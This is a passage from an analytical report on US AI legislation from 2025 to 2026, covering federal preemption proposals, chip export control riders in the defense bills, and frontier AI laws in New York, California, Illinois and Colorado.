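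A new under secretary of commerce would write the rules and license the assessors. States would lose lawmaking power in this area, but their attorneys general could still sue to enforce the federal duties. A federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state lawsuits on hold.

The preemption clause is close to the one-to-one exchange Bullock had asked for. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors and the states' own purchasing rules. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force. According to the summary, the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, but a state could argue that an obligation it enacted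 in 2025 is not new.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that the June draft lacked. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding, and the developer could challenge an order in court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

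This last rule would give developers some protection from the executive branch, in addition to the bill's protection from the states. On June 12 the administration had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. The bill would replace such ad hoc restrictions with a procedure, although officials could still cite other grounds for restricting a model.

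Bullock could not see what would happen under the June draft to a company whose safeguards were inadequate, and that weakness seems to remain. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, requires the company to answer each recommendation in writing and publish a redacted version of the assessment, or risk fines. But if the company does both and fixes little, the bill's penalties for assessments do not seem to apply unless the risk becomes imminent.

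The sponsors' summary mentions no expiry date. If the bill has none, the preemption and the duties would be permanent, and Bullock's worry about locking in a framework designed in 2026 would become more serious. The under secretary could revise the detailed rules, which helps, but could only raise the size thresholds. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing or less money, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

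| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Frontier AI, workforce, cybersecurity, research | Frontier AI | The most capable models |
| Main federal powers and duties | Public risk frameworks, incident reports, outside audits | Similar duties in three tiers, plus emergency orders | Duty of care, power to block releases |
| State laws displaced | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of models | New obligations in three areas of catastrophic risk | Some state AI laws, extent unpublished |
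| Expiry | Three years for duties and preemption | None in the sponsors' summary | Unpublished |

### The Senate talks and the midterm elections

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page recorded no House action after the bill's referral to committee, and by September the Senate had become the likelier place for a law. Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill, though they published no text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters account of its terms. Developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws.

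Negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Cantwell then raised concerns on X in a dispute over how far the bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Semafor that the committee could now vote on a bill only in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). To concentrate on child safety, he had canceled a committee vote planned for the summer.

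In November, Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027. H.R. 9925 and every other pending bill will expire when this Congress ends, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Republicans will also lose the option of passing preemption by simple majority in another reconciliation bill. Any deal after January will need Democratic leaders to bring it to the floor.

Trump can still veto any bill Democrats pass. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto threat to push Democrats toward lighter rules. It could just as easily result in no legislation. Democrats would need two-thirds of each chamber to impose AI requirements without the president's consent, and he can't get Congress to preempt state laws without their support. Both sides can accept the current situation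 for a while, since Democrats have the state laws and the administration has its executive order and lawsuits.

On November 19 Trahan published a new summary that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal bill would stand and only weaker ones would be preempted. This answers Carson's complaint about a ceiling, but it removes most of what developers wanted from the deal. Companies would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter state ones, roughly as they would if Congress passed the duties with no preemption clause.

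The industry group CCIA is still asking for a single rulebook (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Both could be true if the federal standard were a floor that let states pass more protective laws. Courts would then have to decide what counts as "more protective", since a state might require more frequent audits than the federal law but accept less independent auditors.

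## Chip export controls and other disputed AI items in the defense bills

In December 2025, negotiators left two disputed AI riders out of the defense act for fiscal year 2026: the preemption of state AI laws and the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. The Senate had already passed the GAIN AI Act in its own defense bill. The negotiators did accept limits on American investment in Chinese technology, after two earlier attempts had failed. Both China measures were considered for the same bill in the same year, so the choice of bill cannot explain why only one became law, which depended mostly on who objected.

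### Who settles the final text

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the four members of Congress who usually settle the final bill. They were Roger Wicker and Mike Rogers, the chairs of the two Armed Services committees, and Jack Reed and Adam Smith, the senior Democrats.

The defense bill's negotiators also seek consent for a rider on a non-defense subject from the committees responsible for that subject. Export controls belong to the Banking Committee in the Senate and the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House, and antitrust law belongs to the Judiciary committees. The Speaker and the Senate majority leader can refuse a rider because they control floor time. The president can threaten a veto, but often doesn't need to if members of his party in the talks act on his objection.

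The public sees almost none of these talks. For the FY2026 act, leaders skipped a formal conference and put the compromise text into S. 1071, an unrelated Senate bill, according to IANS's *US Congress unveils compromise fiscal 2026 defense bill*. The bill was originally about moving one man's remains out of a military cemetery in Texas.

### The GAIN AI Act

The act's full name was the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American companies before exporting them to China and other "countries of concern", according to a report from The Hill that the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) reposted. Its main sponsor was Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Microsoft and Amazon, which are very large buyers of these chips, supported it. Nvidia, which makes most of them, said American customers did not face a shortage.

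In early October 2025, the Senate passed its defense bill with the act included. Because senators voted on the whole bill, the result shows that few of them thought the section was worth fighting over, but it is weaker evidence of how many actively wanted it.

The White House resisted, having moved away from the Republicans who favored tight controls on China. In the first week of December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to Washington and argued against the act to Trump, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. He also met privately with Republican senators. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, complained that he wanted to "lobby Republicans in secret rather than explain himself", as Brown (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The meeting did not convince every Republican. John Kennedy of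 Louisiana told reporters that Huang was not an objective source on chip sales to China, and remarked on his great wealth (Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*).

Huang called the decision to leave the act out wise, according to Particle.news' *Congress Leaves GAIN AI Out of Defense Bill*. News of the decision came out in the same week as his meetings, so the meetings may have confirmed a choice that negotiators had already made. The White House's objection probably mattered more. On December 8, the day after the committees published the text, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip in China. A law giving American buyers priority would have complicated this change in policy.

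When negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of that year's defense act, some senators were already advancing a separate proposal, the SAFE chips bill, to block sales of the H200 and the newer Blackwell generation to China for 30 months. That proposal came too late to be included in the defense act. On December 17 the Senate approved the final text 77 to 20 (The Washington Times, 2025), without a vote on restoring the GAIN AI Act.

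### How the investment rules got through

Export controls bar American companies from selling certain technology to China, but for years American investors could still fund Chinese companies developing it. In 2023, President Biden ordered the Treasury Department to restrict such investments, though a later president could have revoked the order. The Treasury's rules, in force since January 2025, ban some investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and require investors to report others.

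The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the FY2026 defense act, put the program into statute. It extended the program to supercomputing and hypersonic weapons, and to countries such as Russia and Iran. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write the new rules.

In July 2023, the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add an earlier, weaker version that only required investors to report their deals to the defense bill as an amendment. It did not become law because Patrick McHenry, chair of the House Financial Services Committee, objected. He preferred sanctions on named Chinese companies to rules covering whole industries. A broader version was in the December 2024 spending package, which failed for reasons unrelated to investment.

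The measure already had near-unanimous support in the Senate in 2023 and had not become noticeably more popular since, but by late 2025 no one with the power to stop it still wanted to. McHenry had left Congress, and his successor, French Hill, accepted a text that combined industry rules with sanctions. The White House had no reason to resist, because Trump had told his officials that February to consider wider restrictions on investment in China.

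A rider needs the consent of everyone who could hold up the bill, so one refusal is usually enough to remove it, even if a majority would vote for it. Leaders who badly want a provision can bargain with a reluctant chair or go around him, so a successful objection may partly show that no leader cared enough to try. That is true of most AI provisions, which are rarely a leader's top priority.

### The FY2027 bill from markup to December

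The House Armed Services Committee approved its FY2027 bill, H.R. 8800, on June 4, 2026, after 14 hours of debate, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate* (2026). Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that much of the argument concerned the war with Iran and how the Pentagon buys weapons. The Senate committee approved its bill, S. 4784, the same month.

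Defense bills usually pass with support from both parties, but the House passed the 2027 bill on July 22 by only 216 to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The bill contained the SAVE America Act, a Republican measure on proof of citizenship for voters (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Negotiators will almost certainly have to remove it to reach 60 votes in the Senate.

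The full Senate did not take up its version before the midterm elections. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, were still comparing the House-passed text with a Senate committee draft in mid-October. The most important AI items were not in that draft. Wicker had agreed to put them in a manager's amendment, a single large amendment that collects changes the bill's managers accept. It contained three bills on chips:

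- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It would also cover Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in foreign data centers.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of checking where exported AI chips are, to catch smuggling.
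- The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips, many of which come from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their export controls with American ones, after which the United States would apply its own controls to their companies.

All three had been through the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and a version of the Chip Security Act had passed there by 42 to 0, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). They therefore had more committee support than the GAIN AI Act did a year earlier.

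### Objections to the chip bills

The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter in September urging congressional leaders to keep the location-tracking bill out of the defense act. The signatories argued that even the impression of government control over American chips would make foreign buyers trust them less. Anthropic was the notable exception among the large AI companies. The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on ASML's behalf. In July, Beijing had condemned the plan to add the bills (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), although that may have won the bills more votes than it lost them.

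The industry's technical objection to chip tracking has held up poorly. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, later said that Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, so this rests on Foster's word. But on November 30 Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to install software that can track its processors for US government audits, which is close to what the association had called potentially infeasible.

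The bill can also be criticized as too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal expertise, examines the text that the House committee approved in March. That text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, longer than the original 2025 bill did. The department could choose periodic on-site audits instead of location signals, and the audits need not be random, so a smuggler who knows when the inspector is coming can put the chips back in time. These are good points, and an amendment in open debate could address them.

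### The last chair to agree

In early November, Huang confirmed a past relationship with a woman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Lawmakers told Reuters that this made the chip bills more likely to pass, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bills, said the White House was the remaining hurdle and that siding with Nvidia against Congress had become damaging for it.

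The administration acted on its own first, issuing a Commerce Department rule on November 16 to close a loophole in the chip controls. The rule was the first policy response to the scandal (Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). A few days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further limits were needed on sales of older Nvidia chips to China (ABC News (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*). His position is compatible with a ban on Blackwell chips but fits less well with a 30-day window in which Congress could block licenses for chips such as the H200.

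Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chair, first signaled support for the bills on December 3, shortly before Huang testified to his committee (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, reports that his was the last approval negotiators needed from a lawmaker. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The three bills had unanimous or broad committee support, Wicker's agreement and sponsors in both parties, but they had still depended on Scott for five months.

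At the hearing, Scott said of chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China but said the company had complied with the law. Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat the GAIN AI Act.

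The scandal probably made it harder for Scott to refuse, but it can't explain the bills' progress before November. By then Nvidia also had less to lose, because it had told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling the H200 there. Scott was also about to lose his leverage, since Democrats take over the Senate in January and Warren, who supports all three bills, is the likely next chair of the Banking Committee. Blocking the bills in December might only have delayed them.

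| Measure | Support it had | Main obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment reporting, FY2024 bill | Senate vote of 91 to 6 | House Financial Services chair | Dropped |
| Investment limits, December 2024 package | Leaders of both parties | Revolt against the whole package | Dropped |
| COINS Act, FY2026 bill | Both parties, new House chair | None by the end | Enacted |
| GAIN AI Act, FY2026 bill | Part of the Senate-passed bill | White House | Dropped |
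| Three chip bills, FY2027 bill | House committee, Armed Services chair | Senate Banking chair until December 3 | Pending |

Trump has not publicly said whether he supports the three bills. The White House declined to comment on them in November. In September, when Democrats pressed for votes during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, a spokesman defended the administration's record on export controls without addressing the bills. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Trump has stood by Huang and telephoned him twice during his brief absence from the company. Trump's silence leaves Republican negotiators freer than they were in 2025, but he could still object late, once he has seen the text.

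That text was not out by December 5. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed the committee drafts and the House bill but no compromise, which Bloomberg expected within days. Until the committees publish it, the terms above come from bills still under negotiation, and at least one has already changed. An earlier draft of the MATCH Act would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the latest version would require American permission.

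### Antitrust and military use

Senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defense bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. AI companies that agreed to delay a dangerous model could therefore be sued, and an exemption could remove that risk for some kinds of cooperation. The idea became more prominent in September as the argument over AI safety grew. In early December, nobody outside the talks knew whether the final text would include it. The exemption would have to get past the Judiciary committees, which tend to guard antitrust law closely, and no scandal has added pressure to pass it.

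The Armed Services committees have jurisdiction over proposals to limit the military's own use of AI, so no outside chair can claim the subject. But the committees' leaders would have to be willing to restrict a department that insists on contracts permitting any lawful use of AI. The House committee's materials for H.R. 8800 include a document on how the bill carries out Trump's agenda, which suggests that the majority has limited interest in doing so. In earlier years Congress only required the Pentagon to tell it about changes to, or waivers of, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. Democrats will be better placed to attempt a firm prohibition in the FY2028 bill, when they hold the chairs.

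### Should the defense bill be "clean"?

In the column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) argued that Congress should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. A clean bill has no riders on other subjects. The general case for one is that military programs should not depend on the outcome of unrelated disputes, and that members should be able to vote on a major trade restriction by itself.

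The objection that unrelated provisions don't belong in a defense bill is weak against the chip bills. The Export Control Reform Act, the permanent legal basis for American controls on commercial technology, was part of the defense act for FY2019. Lawmakers also want to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, which is a defense goal. The objection is much stronger against the SAVE America Act.

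The argument about scrutiny is stronger. House committees examined versions of all three bills, but negotiators have since rewritten parts of them in private. If the timetable resembles last year's, members will have a few days to read the result and no chance to amend it. The loose audit rules that Rehman identified would become law with everything else.

If the defense act had passed without the chip rider, there would probably have been no chip law in 2026, because Senate Democrats spent September asking for votes on the chip bills and did not get them. The Commerce Department can tighten controls quickly, as it did in November, but it can loosen them just as quickly. Warren thinks Congress should set the policy by law because the administration might otherwise bargain it away in talks with China. Opponents' main objection is that a law would take away this flexibility.

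The 18-month limit in the AI Overwatch Act is a partial compromise. If Trump signs the bill in December, the ban on Blackwell-class sales could end in mid-2028. Nvidia will probably have released newer generations by then, and officials will have to decide whether a chip that was at the frontier in 2026 still needs to be restricted.

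## State AI laws: budget bills, single-subject bills and later amendments

State legislatures have written most of the binding rules on private AI companies in the United States, which is why Congress keeps debating whether to override them. New York's constitution barely restricts bundling, and in 2025 its legislature put two AI rules in a budget bill and passed a third, on frontier developers, as a standalone bill. California, Colorado and Illinois have stricter single-subject rules and passed their main AI laws as standalone bills.

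### How single-subject rules work

Under California's constitution, a statute may "embrace but one subject", and its title must name that subject. Colorado and Illinois have similar clauses. The aim is to stop legislators from trading votes on unrelated measures and from passing a measure under a title that doesn't reveal it.

Legislative lawyers apply the rule first, when they draft a bill and its title. In Colorado, a committee chair can reject an amendment that does not fit the title. Courts apply the rule afterwards, if someone affected by a law sues. Judges usually ask only whether the parts of an act are reasonably connected, but they are sometimes stricter. In *Johnson v. Edgar* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down an entire act that combined provisions on child sex offenders, a fee on fuel and employers' eavesdropping on staff under the heading of public safety. The California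 and Colorado constitutions void only the parts of an act that its title does not cover.

A single-subject rule is hard to apply to a budget, which covers nearly everything a state does. Colorado and Illinois exempt appropriation bills from the rule but require those bills to contain only appropriations. Policy changes then go into separate bills that accompany the budget, known in California as trailer bills. The rule is hard to apply to these too, because almost any policy has some cost and so some link to the budget. In *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), the California Supreme Court held that a trailer bill changing about 150 sections of law broke the rule because "fiscal affairs" was too broad to count as one subject. California legislators now pass a set of trailer bills each year, each on one area of policy, though an area can still be very broad.

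New York's single-subject clause covers only private and local bills. A separate clause keeps unrelated provisions out of appropriation bills, but it does not apply to the companion bills in which the governor submits policy changes. These budget bills can therefore contain whatever the governor and legislative leaders agree to include.

### Two AI rules in New York's budget

New York's AI rules were in S3008-C, formally the transportation, economic development and environmental conservation bill of the 2025–26 budget. The New York State Assembly's *A03008 Summary* lists 40 parts, including ones on ski passes, deer hunting and a plan to put a statue of Harriet Tubman in the US Capitol. Part U regulates AI companions and Part X covers algorithmic pricing.

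AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) reproduces the companion rules, which apply to systems that simulate a sustained human relationship with a user. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect signs that a user is considering suicide or self-harm, and refer that user to a crisis service. It must also tell users they are not communicating with a human, at the start and then at least every three hours. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, and the money goes to a new suicide prevention fund. The pricing rule requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

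The companion provisions drew on two bills that Senator Kristen Gonzalez had first introduced in the 2024 session, according to the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (2025). Members of both chambers introduced the pricing rule as standalone bills in March 2025, and negotiators later added it to the budget (Digital Policy Alert's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act* (2025)).

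New York's constitution normally requires a bill to be on legislators' desks in its final form for three days before a vote, but the governor can waive the wait with a "message of necessity". The final text of S3008-C is dated May 6, 2025. Both chambers passed it the next day under such messages, the Senate by 40 to 22, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on May 9, according to the bill history from FastDemocracy (2025). Newsday reported that the budget was by then more than a month late, which gave lawmakers and the governor a reason to hurry.

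The Senate took up several budget bills on May 7. The New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2025) covers the nine-and-a-half-hour sitting in 444 pages. Senators finished the bill before S3008-C on page 2727 and were well into the bill after it by page 2794. They therefore covered all 40 parts of S3008-C in fewer than 70 pages, or less than an hour and a half at the day's average pace.

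During that day's debates on the other budget bills, Republicans complained about haste. Jack Martins objected that one of the bills had arrived "a few hours ago" after months of negotiations. Thomas O'Mara said that several pension provisions had appeared at the last minute. Liz Krueger, who chaired the finance committee, replied that most had been in the two chambers' earlier proposals. Her defense also applies to the two AI rules, since both had already existed as bills.

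Still, more time might have exposed a weakness in the definition of an AI companion. A system qualifies only if it remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue on personal matters. Because the law joins these conditions with "and", an operator could argue that it doesn't cover a companion that never raises feelings unprompted. A similar "and" was undermining the exemption for general laws in the House moratorium that same month. The New York rules also exempt systems "primarily designed and marketed" for research or technical help. The makers of general-purpose chatbots may well claim this exemption, although many people use those chatbots for company.

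An earlier version of the budget bill's pricing rule would have barred sellers from using data on protected characteristics, such as race, to charge some people more or deny them service. This provision was left out of the final version. Alston & Bird, a law firm that compared the versions, noted that the state's anti-discrimination law might still cover such conduct.

Another firm's summary, Olshan's *New York Quietly Passes Critical Consumer Protection Measures in Budget Bill*, warned that rules enacted through the budget could take online sellers by surprise. The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the mandatory notice violated businesses' freedom of speech. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case (Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rejects challenge to NY’s retail law*), and the federation appealed in October 2025, according to MLex's *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing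 law ruling* (2025). The appeal was still open in February 2026, when EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting the state. The federation could have made the same free-speech claim against a standalone law, because the claim concerned the rule's content.

### The RAISE Act and its rewrite

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, was a standalone bill, so legislators could vote on it separately from other measures. Its Senate version dates from March 27, 2025, and both chambers had passed it by June 12 (BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025)). Legislators had eleven weeks to examine it, although the final votes came in the usual rush before the session ended.

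Hochul did not sign until December 19. A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can offer to sign it if legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill amending it early the next year. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because each new law becomes a numbered chapter. The promise is not legally binding, but both sides have to work together again within weeks. Governors once used chapter amendments mainly to fix typos, but the law firm Clark Hill notes that the changes have recently become more substantive.

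Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul wrote that the RAISE Act imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She proposed replacing the whole text, and talks reached a stalemate before legislative leaders won some concessions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The agreed version mostly follows the California law that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed in September.

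The rewrite defines a large developer by annual revenue (more than $500 million) instead of computing power. It cuts the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones at most $3 million instead of $30 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The legislature's version had also barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, which California's law does not do. Some of the stricter provisions survived. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must pay assessments that fund oversight (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, 2026).

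| | Budget rules | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | January 22, 2025, with the budget bill | March 27, 2025 |
| Passage | May 7, 2025, a day after the final text | June 12, 2025; rewrite in early 2026 |
| Governor's signature | May 9, 2025 | December 19, 2025; rewrite on March 27, 2026 |
| Start date in the text | July 2025 (pricing), November 2025 (companions) | January 1, 2027 |
| Main losses in negotiation | Ban on using protected-class data in pricing | Compute-based threshold, higher penalties |

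The budget was much faster, but it is less clear that the standalone bill got more scrutiny before its final terms were settled. Hochul and the legislative leaders settled the budget text in private before the vote and the RAISE Act text in private after it, and most of what legislators had approved in the RAISE Act in June never took effect. Lawmakers introduced the rewrite publicly in January, which gave outsiders weeks to read it, but the leaders had already promised to pass it. The advantage of the standalone route was that the public could see what Hochul had demanded. Reporters covered the weakening of the RAISE Act for months, while the ban on using protected-class data disappeared between two drafts of a 40-part budget bill.

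### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

California's first attempt to regulate frontier developers was SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting.

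After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study the problem, whereas Hochul later negotiated a rewrite. Wiener built a narrower bill partly on the academics' report. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. He described it as a blueprint for other states while the country lacked a federal framework (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). New York adopted much of it within months.

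The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) still selects developers by size. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 therefore cannot fully explain why he accepted its successor, SB 53. The requirements changed more than the selection criteria. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and any frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The state cannot block a release or reject a weak framework.

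The single-subject rule did not constrain SB 53 much. Its title gives its subject simply as artificial intelligence, and the act adds provisions to three codes. Besides imposing duties on developers, it protects employees who report dangers and creates a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. Although SB 53 is a standalone law, its CalCompute provisions have no effect until a budget act or another measure funds them.

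The Assembly also added the central part of SB 53, the duty to publish safety frameworks, fairly late. The Senate had already approved the bill, and the amendments were finalized on September 5, 2025, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). A week later, as the session was ending, the Senate accepted the changes by 29 to 8 (Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). By then, senators could only accept or reject the Assembly's version. But a 2016 amendment to the California constitution requires the final text to be public for 72 hours before the vote, and SB 53's was public for about a week, compared with a day for New York's budget text.

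Three clauses in SB 53 anticipate federal rules. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The third, more unusual clause lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California will treat it as complying with the state's reporting rules. A developer that breaks the federal standard after making this declaration also breaks California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard weakens.

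This lets a company avoid duplicate reports without leaving a gap when federal policy changes. It could also make voluntary federal guidance enforceable, since guidance documents qualify and a company that opts in can face state penalties. The arrangement covers only incident reporting, so a developer must still publish its framework and model reports under California's rules, regardless of federal requirements.

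Illinois built on the California and New York laws with SB 315. The House passed it unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must also have a yearly independent audit starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first meet the definition of a large developer, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

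Illinois legislators bargained over their bill before passing it. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments specified who could act as an auditor, protected companies' confidential information, ruled out lawsuits by private citizens and moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. In exchange for these changes, legislators kept the audit requirement. SB 1047 would also have required audits, but the final RAISE Act does not.

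### Colorado's act that never took effect

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, had a much wider reach than the frontier laws. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, health care, education, housing and other necessities. Companies that built or used these "high-risk" systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Those that used them, including many ordinary employers, landlords and lenders, would also have had to assess the systems' impact every year.

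According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), Polis signed the act despite "reservations" and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. The long wait was meant to leave time for amendments, but an attempt in the 2025 regular session failed.

Polis then called a special session for August 2025, mainly to close a state budget gap caused by the federal One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and added the AI act to the agenda. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the act's original sponsor, offered a narrower replacement. Talks broke down over how to divide liability between the companies that develop AI systems and those that use them, and legislators agreed only to delay the start date to June 30, 2026.

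The legislature passed the third attempt, SB 26-189, on May 9, 2026, after two years and three sessions of trying (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026)), and Polis signed it five days later. It replaces the old provisions with rules on "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. The rules apply from January 1, 2027.

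The new act drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Companies must instead tell people about the technology, explain an unfavorable outcome, let people correct their data and offer a meaningful human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The act also voids contract clauses that would shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to someone else (Holland & Knight, 2026).

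The old act would have required companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The replacement relies more on the person who loses the job or apartment to notice that something is wrong and ask. But a single rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether a system rejects one group more often than another.

Supporters of the change had practical reasons. Technology companies had warned that the original act would lead firms to avoid Colorado, and businesses with customers or employees there worried about its cost (Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*). Rodriguez agreed that the first version had been "pretty aggressive" and told CBS News (2026), "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time". The suit by xAI and the Justice Department came after most of these concerns had been raised.

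Colorado's trouble came from the breadth of SB 24-205. Nearly every industry in the state had some reason to object, and a rule that works for a hospital may not suit a bank. The single-subject rule did not cause the trouble, and neither did haste in a larger bill, since SB 24-205 was a standalone measure. A comprehensive act can run into much the same coalition problem as an omnibus even when it covers only one subject.

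### Delays, agency powers and follow-up bills

Postponing a law is the easiest way to amend it, because legislators only have to agree on a new date. Colorado's strict act would have taken effect on its first start date if legislators did nothing, so its supporters should have had the stronger bargaining position. But that advantage depended on people believing the legislature would let that happen. After the delay in August 2025, opponents had good reason to expect another delay or a weaker law. The replacement is weaker and starts six months later than the old act would have.

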